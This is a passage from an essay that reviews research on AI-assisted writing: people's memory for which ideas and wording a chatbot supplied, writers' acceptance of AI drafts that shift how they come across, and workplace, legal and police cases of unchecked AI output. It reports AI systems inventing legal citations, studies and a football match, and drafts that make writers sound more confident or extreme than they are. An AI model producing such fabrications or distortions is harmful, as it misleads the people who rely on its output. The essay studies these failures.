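No published study appears to have tested this claim directly. A direct test would need to log the words the model produced and later ask writers to mark them in the finished text. Dycke and colleagues had detailed logs but used them to compare definitions of AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, readers highlighted suspicious words and phrases in text they had not written. PsyPost's *How college students actually use AI for their writing assignments* describes the closest example of writers marking individual phrases, a college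 pilot programme in which students marked any wording from ChatGPT in blue. Across 50 papers they marked 8.2% of the words, mostly small phrases within their own sentences, although their instructors would have allowed up to half. The students were disclosing their use of ChatGPT, not taking a memory test, so the marks can't show how many of its phrases they overlooked.

Even a complete log would leave the source of some phrases in dispute. In the main experiment of *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI suggestion wrote answers that resembled it in vocabulary, structure and sentiment, and the resemblance went beyond word-for-word copying. If an employee types a phrase she read in a suggestion a minute earlier, the log will record it as hers.

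The claim therefore rests on studies that tested passages, whole sentences or ideas. Their results support part of it and contradict another part.

### Readers looking for the switch

The oldest of these tests is the game in which students looked for the sentence where a model takes over from a human author. *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) introduced it on a website called Real or Fake Text. In the later study with students, Dugan and colleagues found that players picked the exact sentence less than a quarter of the time. When a passage did contain AI text, players stopped at one of the model's sentences in 72.3% of rounds. That figure overstates their skill, because a player choosing at random would do this about half the time, and a player who always waited for the last sentence would do it every time.

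The researchers also included 100 rounds in which a news article switched to a completely different human-written article. They expected these to be trivial, but players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5, compared with 2.08 for the game as a whole. Some of the low scores must therefore be due to inattention and the scoring rules, not just the similarity between human and AI sentences.

Players did slightly better with recipes, where they could check each step against the list of ingredients and notice, for example, a step that added cream when the list had none. Such contradictions were common in text from GPT-2, which wrote most of the passages, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

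Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023), in *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*, later trained programs on the same passages. The best program found the exact switch 49.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the players on this version of the data. The players had missed evidence in the text. The comparison is a little unfair to them, though, because the program saw all ten sentences at once and they had to decide one sentence at a time.

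None of the players had written any part of the passages, so the game measures only how well a stranger can find where the human and model text meet. A writer can also rely on memory of what they wrote.

### The AI memory gap

The best evidence on that memory comes from an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, who asked people a week later where their ideas and sentences had come from. The ideas were typically three words long and the sentences 26 words. When an idea had to come from the chatbot, participants could paste the chatbot's words and delete some, but they couldn't type their own, so the researchers knew where each idea had come from.

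The four sentences in the employee's paragraph match the experiment's four combinations of idea and wording. The table shows the researchers' statistical model estimates of how often a typical participant named each source correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Sentence in the employee's report | Source of the idea | Source of the wording | Right about the idea | Right about the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
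| Six customers have complained | Herself | Herself | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| The northern depot lost two drivers | Herself | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Depots often run short of drivers | Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Move one driver north | Chatbot | Herself | 37.7% | 79.0% |

If the employee's memory were like theirs and her answers were independent, she would have about an 18% chance of correctly naming the source of all four ideas, and about a 52% chance of doing so for the wording of all four sentences.

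Zindulka and colleagues summarise the results as odds, and a drop in odds is easy to mistake for an error rate. When people had done everything themselves, they gave about 12 right answers about whose idea it was for every wrong one. When they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, that fell to about 0.6. The odds were 95% lower, but people were wrong 62% of the time. When the idea was theirs and the wording was the chatbot's, the odds were 86% lower than for all-human work, and people were wrong 36% of the time.

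A score of 37.7% is also well below chance. People who had forgotten the source and guessed without bias would have been right half the time. These participants must have had a reason to prefer the wrong answer, and the obvious explanation is that they remembered writing the sentence and concluded that the idea was theirs too.

The same habit could explain why people did better when the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the wording. Suppose someone remembers only who worded each sentence and assumes the idea came from the same source. Given the scores for wording, they would be right about roughly 90% of the ideas when the sources were the same and roughly 20% when they differed. The real scores are less extreme but follow the same pattern. Zindulka and colleagues recommend keeping a piece of work consistently human or consistently AI-assisted to support memory. This would probably make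 people's answers more accurate, but perhaps only because their assumption would be right more often. People were in fact least likely to remember working on a sentence at all when the chatbot had done both steps (87.9%, compared with 97.6% for all-human work).

Participants correctly identified the source of a whole sentence's wording at least 79% of the time in every condition, which contradicts the claim that most AI users can't identify the model's contribution. Some of this success may come from style rather than memory. Participants saw the sentences again during the test, and 58.2% said that features such as tone, grammar or British rather than American spelling could help them decide.

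Zindulka and colleagues argue that participants must have relied mostly on memory, because readers in other studies recognise AI text only 50% to 55% of the time. But those readers were judging strangers' writing. People know their own habits much better, so they may notice more easily when a sentence isn't in their style. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing, and estimated that participants who recognised a sentence recalled the source of its wording 62% of the time and the source of its idea 39% of the time. These estimates could still include some cases where participants inferred the source from the style.

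The differences between the rows of the table are more reliable than the exact percentages. The paper gives an overall score of 72.8% for wording, which is lower than all four estimates, perhaps because the overall score counts forgotten sentences as errors.

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When they judged where an idea came from, their confidence averaged 85 if they had done everything themselves and 80 if they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, although their accuracy was 55 percentage points lower in the second case. In that case, more confident answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. At the end, participants overestimated their total scores by 12% for ideas and 6% for wording.

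People also said they remembered working on about 27% of the sentences that were new to them. The share was 39% for new sentences about a problem they had worked on, even though each of these contained a distinctive name, such as "AquaClean" for a type of kelp, that should have made it easy to reject.

Participants in the experiment had little reason to remember which wording came from the model. They wrote 40 sentences about problems such as plastic in the ocean, and fewer than 10% guessed that the second session would test their memory. The employee wrote one report about depots she knows, so she may remember more. But each sentence in the experiment had one recorded source for its wording, whereas in the texts that Dycke and colleagues logged, a single sentence could change author several times. People would probably find it much harder to remember who wrote what in those texts a week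 later, but no one has measured this.

### How a suggestion becomes one's own idea

Zindulka and colleagues explain their results with the source monitoring framework, the leading psychological theory of source memory. According to this theory, people infer where an idea came from rather than retrieving a reliable stored label. They draw on memories of what they saw or heard, where and when it happened, how they felt, and what mental effort it took. If the employee remembers going through the records to trace the delays, she can reasonably conclude that the finding about the northern depot is hers.

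When such details are missing or could fit either source, people rely on weaker signs, such as how familiar an idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. Fluent text is easy to process, and people can mistake this ease for a sign that they wrote it.

The error could arise with the recommendation to move a driver. The chatbot suggests it in the middle of a long reply about the firm's own depots. The employee considers whether the southern depot can spare anyone, decides that the cost would be low, and types the sentence. A week later, she has forgotten the line in the reply but remembers weighing up the plan and finding the words. She did do that work, but she mistakes her memories of it for memories of having the idea.

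People made similar mistakes long before chatbots. Zindulka and colleagues cite an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which participants alternated between solving word puzzles themselves and copying material from an experimenter, and later misattributed much of the material. People also unknowingly claim one another's ideas after brainstorming together. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper about a voice assistant that shows the person's words and the AI's in different colours, cites evidence that people claim ideas as their own after improving them.

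Several features of AI suggestions probably make the problem worse. They fit the text the person is writing, so their content doesn't stand out. The writer can edit them at once, which adds her own effort to the model's words. Many tools also place them directly in the document. In the editor built for the experiment in *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), suggestions appear in grey and turn black when the writer accepts them, so they then look exactly like her own text. A chatbot also won't object if the writer takes credit for its suggestion, as a colleague might.

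The theory also helps explain why people make errors in both directions. Using a model, the researchers estimated that when participants couldn't remember the source, they guessed "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for wording. Little about an idea could seem foreign, while a smooth sentence resembles what people expect from a chatbot. This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from the effect of the test's design, which showed participants the sentences but not the original ideas.

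Suggestions can also influence opinions. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces an abstract describing two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that offered biased completions. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. A person in this situation could sincerely say that a text expresses their own view, and a log of the wording would not show where that view came from.

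### Feeling like the author

A writer who remembers that a model wrote the text may still put only her own name on it. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, using GPT-3 to write personalised texts such as postcards in two experiments with 30 and 96 people. Participants generally didn't regard themselves as the owners or authors of the AI's text, yet they tended not to name the AI as an author, which the researchers call the AI ghostwriter effect. Tailoring the text to the person's own style didn't change this effect. Participants who had more influence over the text felt more like its owners.

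The second experiment compared the AI with a supposed human ghostwriter. Participants were more willing to regard the human as the owner of the text, so the gap between who they felt owned it and who they declared as its author was larger than with the AI. They gave similar reasons for not crediting the human or the AI.

These people hadn't forgotten anything, so the effect is separate from the memory gap. It may also be weaker at work. Few people would expect a postcard to credit a ghostwriter, and the experiments took place before journals and other institutions began publishing rules on crediting AI. An employee whose firm requires disclosure has a clearer reason to mention the chatbot.

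A feeling of ownership could still be useful if it reflected how much of the text a person had written. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) found some sign of this. In the study, 302 people wrote an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1 and rated, after each exchange, how confident they were that they could do the task alone. For 83 of them, this confidence fell by at least two points on a seven-point scale. Compared with the 171 whose confidence stayed stable, these participants felt less ownership of their essays, which also shared more three-word sequences with the model's replies. But participants reported their sense of ownership immediately after writing, and a difference between groups doesn't show that any one person can judge their own share.

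Zhang and colleagues found that people felt less ownership of texts they wrote with AI suggestions, even though accepted suggestions made up only roughly 30% of those texts. The 176 participants wrote an email alone, a proposal with one-sentence AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from the same kind of AI, described as a writing coach called "Emma". On a seven-point scale, ownership was about one point lower for the proposal than for the email and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Each kind of help went with a different kind of document, so some of the drop could be because people feel less attached to proposals than to emails.

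The test of personalised suggestions doesn't have this weakness. The researchers randomly chose half the participants to submit a writing sample, and the AI then imitated its style. This increased the participants' feeling of ownership by 0.43 points, even though it also increased the AI's share of their text by about five percentage points.

People can also create this resemblance themselves by editing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people work on texts in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows, eulogies and apologies. Each person wrote two texts alone. For four more texts, they listed the details to include, OpenAI's o4-mini drafted about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing the draft to sound like themselves.

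The researchers measured style with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same author tend to get similar lists. Editing moved the drafts towards the writer's own style and away from the model's. It also moved them closer to the writer's style than to other participants' styles, so people weren't just making the text sound more human in general. Some participants removed em dashes or simplified flowery phrases, one changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and others added religious language or British spelling.

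Even so, the edited texts remained much closer to the model's style than to the writer's unassisted style. They also resembled other people's edited texts more than the writer's own unassisted work. The writers didn't seem to notice. On average, they rated the edited texts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their personal style.

This may be because the writers overlooked traces of the model, or because the program measured features that they don't consider part of their style. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also had only two unassisted texts from each person, written for different occasions from the edited ones, which may have made the edited texts seem less like the writer's style than they were. The program's measurements correlated only weakly with the writers' ratings (0.24).

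Under either interpretation, it is harder to work out from the style who wrote a passage. Many participants in the memory experiment used style as a clue, and it probably helped them because most of the chatbot's sentences still sounded like a chatbot. After editing, a draft may sound right to the writer even though most of its wording is still the model's. Baumler and colleagues' participants would therefore have had one fewer clue to where their drafts had come from, although the study did not include a test of whether they later forgot.

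### What a disclosure from memory is worth

People often have to report their use of AI some time after writing. Zindulka and colleagues give the examples of journals that ask about manuscripts drafted before their disclosure rules existed, and courts that may ask lawyers, months after a filing, which parts AI generated. The memory experiment covered only a week, so it doesn't measure how accurate reports are after longer delays, but there is little reason to expect source memory to improve with time.

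Combining the four estimates in the table gives a rough measure of how often writers' honest reports would be wrong. In the experiment, half the ideas came from the chatbot. If participants recognised equal numbers of sentences in each condition, about 35% of the ideas they claimed as their own were the chatbot's, and about 27% of the ideas they credited to the chatbot were their own. For wording, both error rates were about 15%. A statement about who worded a text is therefore considerably more reliable than one about who thought of its content.

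These shares change with the amount of AI use. A writer who words everything herself, takes one idea in ten from a chatbot, and has the same memory as the participants would disclose only 38% of the chatbot's ideas. She would also credit the chatbot with about 8% of her own ideas. Because nine in ten ideas are hers, those mistakes would make up nearly two thirds of the ideas she disclosed as the chatbot's.

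If the employee mistakenly claims the chatbot's recommendation as her own, the manager has less reason to check it, and she may trust it more herself. If she mistakenly credits the chatbot with something she worked out from the records, she loses credit for it, and the manager may spend time checking the part of the report that least needs it.

Asking her whether she is sure would help very little, because participants were almost as confident about chatbot ideas they had put into their own words as about work they had done alone. An incomplete disclosure is also weak evidence of dishonesty, because her statement would look the same whether she left the chatbot out deliberately, as people did with their postcards, or sincerely believed that moving a driver was her idea. She could avoid relying on memory by keeping the conversation, or by marking the chatbot's ideas as well as its wording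 while she writes.

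## What gets through when AI writes in someone's name?

The employee at the delivery firm has a chance to catch the chatbot's mistakes when she reads its draft before signing it. The conversation is still on her screen, so she doesn't have to rely on source memory to tell which ideas were hers. She also knows more about the depots than the customer does. If people check AI drafts carefully before putting their names to them, it matters much less whether later readers can recognise the text as AI-written.

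### What writers change and what they accept

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this check. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph for them, based on only the rating, only the list of reasons or their own full paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the model's version until it reflected their opinion.

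Writers changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and a typical edited paragraph was still 96% similar to the model's version, on a measure that compares texts character by character. When asked which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, writers chose the AI's in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own, so choosing the AI's saved them no work. In about half the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better.

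The most revealing paragraphs are those the model wrote from only a rating, such as 80 out of 100 for agreement with a proposal, because it had to supply every reason itself. Writers still edited fewer than 30% of these paragraphs and preferred them to their own more than half the time. They may well have agreed with the reasons, but the argument they accepted as a statement of their views was not one they had made.

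The researchers then showed the paragraphs to 10,017 other people, who rated the writers on 29 characteristics without any hint that AI was involved. The main comparison left out AI paragraphs whose writers had preferred their own version, since they would probably not have used the AI one. With AI help, the same people seemed more confident (by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale) and more extreme in their political opinions (by 4.5 points). They also seemed better educated, with 5.3 times the odds of a higher education rating. Readers also thought they were richer, more optimistic, less angry and more likely to be native English speakers.

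Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes of this kind.

| Change in how the text or writer seems | Size of the change with AI (100-point scale) | Acceptability to writers (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers welcomed the improvements in quality and disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that had both effects.

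The paper calls these differences "distortions", which assumes that a person's own paragraph reflects their views better than the AI version. But someone who struggles to put a strong opinion into words may seem milder than they are, so the AI version could be more accurate. Many of the writers evidently thought it was. This defence doesn't apply to education or native language, because rewriting a paragraph can't change either.

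The effect on confidence was greatest for people whose own writing sounded unsure. Writers near the bottom of the range gained 18.3 points, while those near the top gained 2.6. Some of this difference may be a statistical artefact, because paragraphs rated low partly by chance would seem to have more room for improvement than they really did. But the confidence ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs also varied less overall, which supports the finding. If the employee isn't sure that the southern depot can spare a driver, her own sentence would probably sound hesitant, and the manager might ask about it. The chatbot's version is likely to sound as certain as the rest of the report, so he would have less reason to ask.

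Asking only for polish reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ratings still moved by an average of 6.0 points across 20 characteristics when the model was asked to improve the writer's full paragraph, and by 4.8 points when it was asked to rewrite it. Both changes are about half the 10.5 points for paragraphs based only on a rating.

These impressions also affected what readers did. In a later experiment, 802 readers received 20 pence in each of four rounds and decided how much to pass on to the author of a paragraph. They knew the amount would triple and the author could return some of it, so giving more showed more trust. Readers gave AI-assisted authors 1.56 pence more than authors who wrote alone. In another experiment with 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further towards the author's position than human paragraphs did, on a 100-point scale.

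Both effects were largest where the AI had most changed the impression of the writer. Where it had changed that impression little, readers gave only 0.58 pence more, and AI paragraphs were no more persuasive. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion causes these effects, not AI assistance itself. This is plausible, but they didn't assign the amount of distortion at random. It tended to be larger where the writer's own paragraph was weaker, and a weak paragraph is easier to improve on, with or without distortion.

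### Warnings and a partial remedy

Röttger and colleagues tested whether warning writers about these effects would make them check more carefully. They gave the same task to 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a warning before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. Depending on the group, the warning described changes that writers dislike, such as seeming more extreme, changes they like, or both. None of the warnings had a statistically significant effect. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred them in 57.8% of cases.

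If the four groups were about equal in size, each produced roughly 500 paragraphs, so the study could easily have missed a small effect, such as a difference of five percentage points in editing, though a large effect is unlikely.

Röttger and colleagues infer that people probably don't accept these drafts out of ignorance. But the warnings described only a general tendency. A writer could believe that AI often exaggerates and still miss the exaggeration in her own paragraph. Marking the exaggerated sentence might work better, though the study didn't test this.

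The researchers also tried to make the drafts themselves more faithful, in a study with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. This time every draft started from a list of reasons. Ordinary drafts made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position, the figure was 6.2 points, but the difference could be due to chance.

A more elaborate method worked better, reducing the effect by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. Using readers' ratings from the main study, the researchers trained one model to predict what position readers would see in an AI draft. They trained another to predict, from the writer's list of reasons, what position readers would see in the writer's own paragraph. The AI then wrote several drafts, and the software chose the one with the smallest gap between the two predictions.

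The improvement made the tool less popular. Writers preferred these drafts to their own paragraphs in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% for ordinary drafts. The more faithful drafts also added less of the confidence and clarity that writers liked. Readers who found a paragraph extreme also tended to find it confident and clear, so reducing one impression weakened the others. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to offer tools that distort less unless someone finds a way around this trade-off.

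People may check more carefully at work than they did in these studies, where they were writing short political paragraphs for strangers and had little to lose. A wrong delivery date is also easier to spot than a slightly overconfident tone. But the participants had just written down their own opinions, which gave them an unusually good standard for checking the draft. An employee who asks a chatbot for a report usually has no version of her own to check it against.

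### Confidence in work that may be wrong

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) examined a task where checking could reveal an outright error. Twenty designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company used an AI agent, a program that can carry out several steps of a task by itself. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, and to explain it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text.

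The data didn't record who had left, as noted in the instructions, so participants had to find a substitute for that information and explain what the results could show. The agent's solutions tended to be circular. For example, it might label people who attend few meetings as leavers, then use the number of meetings to predict who leaves. Its predictions would match those labels nearly every time, but the company would learn nothing from them about who really leaves. Of the 15 notebooks that presented a trained model, 11 had this kind of fault.

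Before starting, participants answered four questions about how much they trusted AI with data work and how comfortable they were delegating it. Those with higher scores were more confident in the finished work (a correlation of 0.68), but their scores were not significantly linked to how valid or complete the graders judged the work to be.

With only 20 people, the true correlation with confidence could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The comparison with validity covers 17 notebooks, because three contained too little to grade, and that is too few to rule out a moderate link between comfort with delegating and quality. The study still gives the manager a reason not to treat an employee's confidence as a substitute for checking.

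Completing the work did not guarantee understanding it either. After the task, the researchers tested whether participants could explain their own model. The seven with the best understanding had completed 30% of the required work on average, while the other eleven in this comparison had completed 76%. Two designers handed in complete notebooks but had not realised what was missing from the data and couldn't explain how their models worked. The time limit probably increased this trade-off, since the company had given real job applicants several days to do the same task without AI.

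Data-science experts scored 51% on understanding, compared with 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the work to several AI agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

Using another AI to check the work would not have fully solved the problem. Ma and colleagues used an AI to draft the scores, then verified each one themselves. They corrected 15 of the 160, mostly for the validity of the predictive model, where the AI grader had sometimes missed the circular reasoning.

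### When the recipient has to check

If the sender doesn't check AI-written work, the recipient has to, or nobody does. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the roughly 990 people who gave usable answers, 187 (18.9%) described senders who left the checking to the recipient. Recipients had to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo work that they could have asked an AI to do themselves.

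The 18.9% counts only people who raised the problem in their own words, and more might have agreed with the complaint if the survey had suggested it. The figure doesn't measure how often colleagues send unchecked work. A much larger group, 63.6%, said that senders should read and verify AI-supported work before passing it on. The respondents all work at one company where AI is already part of routine work, so their opinions may not represent other workplaces.

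Choudhuri and colleagues cite another survey, in which 38% of US desk workers said they had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks complete but is poor. Recipients estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Such estimates depend on people recognising AI work, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed and may include bad work that a person wrote without AI.

Seventy-six of the Microsoft employees treated stock phrases and formatting associated with AI as signs that nobody had reviewed the work. They could be wrong, because a person may have written the text, or may have verified every figure in a chatbot's draft and left its em dashes alone. Polish can also make unchecked work look reliable, and one respondent complained of drafts where "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". This fits the study by Röttger and colleagues, in which AI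 made writers sound more confident whatever they knew about the subject.

Knowing that AI wrote a text doesn't settle who should check it. Fourteen respondents objected to colleagues who labelled a text as AI-generated and asked the recipient to verify it. One compared this to subcontracting.

Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, offer a broader explanation of why unreviewed work gets through. Many workplaces treat an adequate deliverable as evidence that someone did the work behind it. For example, a report on late orders once implied that somebody had gone through the orders. Now a chatbot can write one from a few notes, so the report may reflect days of investigation or a few minutes of prompting.

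The evidence comes from 1,250 short interviews that Anthropic's AI interviewer held with workers. One developer who used AI to write business descriptions said that "nobody seems to question the source". Another worker had AI do all the work on a database design, and colleagues now came to that worker for expert advice. A bigger danger than a bad design is that colleagues rely on knowledge the worker may not have. Similarly, a manager may accept an employee's report partly because he assumes the employee can explain it if a customer asks.

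In one interview, the owner of a small handyman business had realised that their graphic designer was using AI. The owner didn't confront the designer, but started writing instructions as though for the AI and wondered whether to "skip the middleman". Recognising the AI use changed how the owner instructed and viewed the designer, but it didn't show whether the designs were good.

Van Nuenen and colleagues also distinguish between hiding who is behind a piece of work and hiding how much effort went into it. When AI threatened the person's voice or ability to stand behind the content, interviewees resisted it in 344 cases and allowed it in 464. When AI hid uncertainty, inattention or lack of effort, they resisted it in only 50 cases and allowed it in 822. The researchers suggest that people protect the things others can detect. A colleague may notice an unfamiliar style, but no software can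 show that someone gave a finished memo no thought.

A technical writer described clients who wanted the writer to use AI but also wanted text that detection software wouldn't flag. The clients left it to the writer to find out whether the content was true. The writer privately checked for invented references by asking the AI to quote the opening of each source.

This evidence is limited because the interviewees described their own behaviour to an AI, and nobody observed their colleagues or inspected their work. A language model did most of the classification, and it agreed fairly well with human coders overall but poorly on whether people could stand behind their work. The comparison of 344 with 464 is therefore less certain than it looks.

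The central argument doesn't depend on those counts. A finished report never proved that its author had been careful, since people could always copy from an old report or make up figures. But a plausible fake used to take time and some knowledge of the subject. A chatbot can now save the time and supply the knowledge, so a tidy report is weaker evidence than it was that its author investigated anything, even if most employees are honest.

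### Three failures and who answered for them

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief that relied on legal authorities AI had made up. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was the local counsel, who represents a client in the local court alongside lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge did not sanction him.

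Like the manager, the local counsel had to stand behind a document that others had prepared. If he had recognised AI writing in the brief, he might have looked up the citations, but he could have done that without suspecting AI. Only looking them up would have shown which authorities didn't exist, because a brief written with AI can also cite real cases.

In a similar case in New York, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the other lawyers, who had uncovered his use of AI. A court can make the sender of an unchecked document pay for the work it causes, but the Microsoft employees who complained about extra work had to absorb it themselves.

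In September 2026, Wellington's mayor, Andrew Little, said that AI had written a significant part of a $435,000 report by the consultancy Deloitte on the council's staffing. The report claimed that the council had 330 too many employees. It later emerged that Deloitte had counted some current employees twice by including vacant roles, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026).

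Little's statement is an allegation about who wrote the text. It doesn't establish that AI caused the double counting, a mistake people also make in spreadsheets. Recognising AI prose might have made the council more suspicious of the report, but comparing the totals with its own staff list would have been a more direct way to find the error, and would have worked even if consultants had written every word. Deloitte, whose analysis the council paid for, has faced public scrutiny.

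Other consultancy reports have contained errors that are easier to connect with AI. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report about AI agents after organisations including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service said that its claims about them were false. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, adds that GPTZero, which sells detection software, attributed the errors to AI. The organisations could find the errors without recognising AI text because they knew how they used AI themselves. KPMG could have checked its claims with them before publication.

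Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a Deloitte report on health care for a Canadian province that cited non-existent studies under the names of real researchers. A reader who knows the field may find such names reassuring, and only a search for the studies would show that they don't exist.

The best-documented case began with police advice about a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham in November 2025. A safety advisory group, in which the council, police and others advise on large events, recommended that Villa sell no tickets to Maccabi's fans. On 24 October, West Midlands Police gave the group a written report to support its assessment of the risks. The report said Maccabi's last UK match was against West Ham in November 2023, but the two clubs had not played then.

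Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, investigated for the government. His *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) says an interviewee traced the false match to a search with Microsoft Copilot. Yet the chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told both the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force hadn't used AI for the report. He had blamed a Google search, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he later wrote to the committee, saying he had only recently learned of Copilot's role.

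If his account is right, the head of the force didn't know about the AI material until more than two months after the report went out. It's hard to see how he could have recognised it by reading, because the sentence names an opponent, a competition and a date, as any sentence about a past match might. An officer could also have put Copilot's false information into his own words, leaving no AI wording to find.

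Looking up Maccabi's past matches would have exposed the error in minutes. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026), the parliamentary committee noted that the force had not yet authorised the use of AI, but found it extraordinary that nobody had cross-checked the information, "whether from AI or elsewhere".

Most of the known errors have no established link to AI. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and connects only the false match with Copilot. The report also claimed that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. The force's own records gave about 2,000, and Dutch police told the inspectors it was 1,200. According to the report, Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police said that one Maccabi fan had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian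 group.

These errors would have stayed in the report even if readers could recognise AI text perfectly. Checking the claims against official Dutch reports and the force's own records could have corrected them. Cooke blames confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that fits their existing beliefs, and found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit. People looking for evidence to support a decision may be less likely to check a convenient claim, whether it comes from Copilot or a colleague.

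Correcting the false match wouldn't have prevented the original decision to exclude the fans. The advisory group made that decision on 16 October, eight days before the written report, after a spoken briefing that contained none of the report's listed errors. But the group's chair said it would use the report to consider the matter afresh, so the errors could still have affected whether the ban stayed.

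Guildford, the head of the force, was the first to be held responsible. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said he bore ultimate responsibility for the force's failure and that she no longer had confidence in him, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). He stepped down, as Wood (2026) reports in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*.

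In August 2026, the IOPC, which investigates complaints about the police in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. A senior officer who led the writing of the report allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. Guildford may have failed to ensure that it received enough scrutiny. The IOPC had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer, and said the investigation might not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

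These allegations correspond roughly to the roles of the employee and the manager. The employee can best say where a claim came from, but the manager can't assume that the employee's silence means AI wasn't involved. Guildford's denial also shows the risk of saying how a document was written without first finding out. Someone who has only read the finished text may answer honestly and still be wrong.

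### When authorship is what people pay for

Checking the content can't settle every dispute about AI text. *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* (Rodriguez Louro, 2026) describes the crime novelist Jerry Falade, who lost a book deal worth more than $2 million. His agents said they could no longer determine how his manuscript was written. Hachette withdrew another novel, *Shy Girl*, in March 2026 amid similar suspicion.

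A novel can contain no factual errors and still disappoint a publisher who paid for a particular person's writing. The publisher also wants to know who wrote the words. Checking facts won't show that, and suspicion doesn't establish that AI wrote either book. By contrast, a report on late deliveries is useful to a customer if its figures and recommendations are sound, whoever chose the words.

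## How does AI use affect trust when it is hidden, suspected or disclosed?

A customer who reads the report on late orders also forms an opinion of the employee who signed it. If the report is clear and thorough, the customer may decide that the employee is competent and takes the problem seriously, and trust her more next time. Trust here means being willing to depend on someone whose actions could harm you. How the chatbot affects that trust depends largely on what the customer knows or suspects about its use.

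### When nobody mentions AI

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 US adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was either a thank-you message from a friend, a nanny's application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT-4o generated all four emails, which the researchers edited only slightly.

One group of readers was told that Alex had written every word, another that Alex had sent a chatbot's text unchanged, and a third that either could be true. A fourth group was told nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

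The table gives average ratings on a scale where 0 is the average for all readers. The last column uses Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations and is a different measure from d′.

| What readers knew about the email | Average impression of Alex | Difference from "Alex wrote it" (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.07 higher, which could be chance |
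| Alex wrote it | 0.39 | – |
| Either was possible | 0.13 | 0.43 lower |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 | 1.69 lower |

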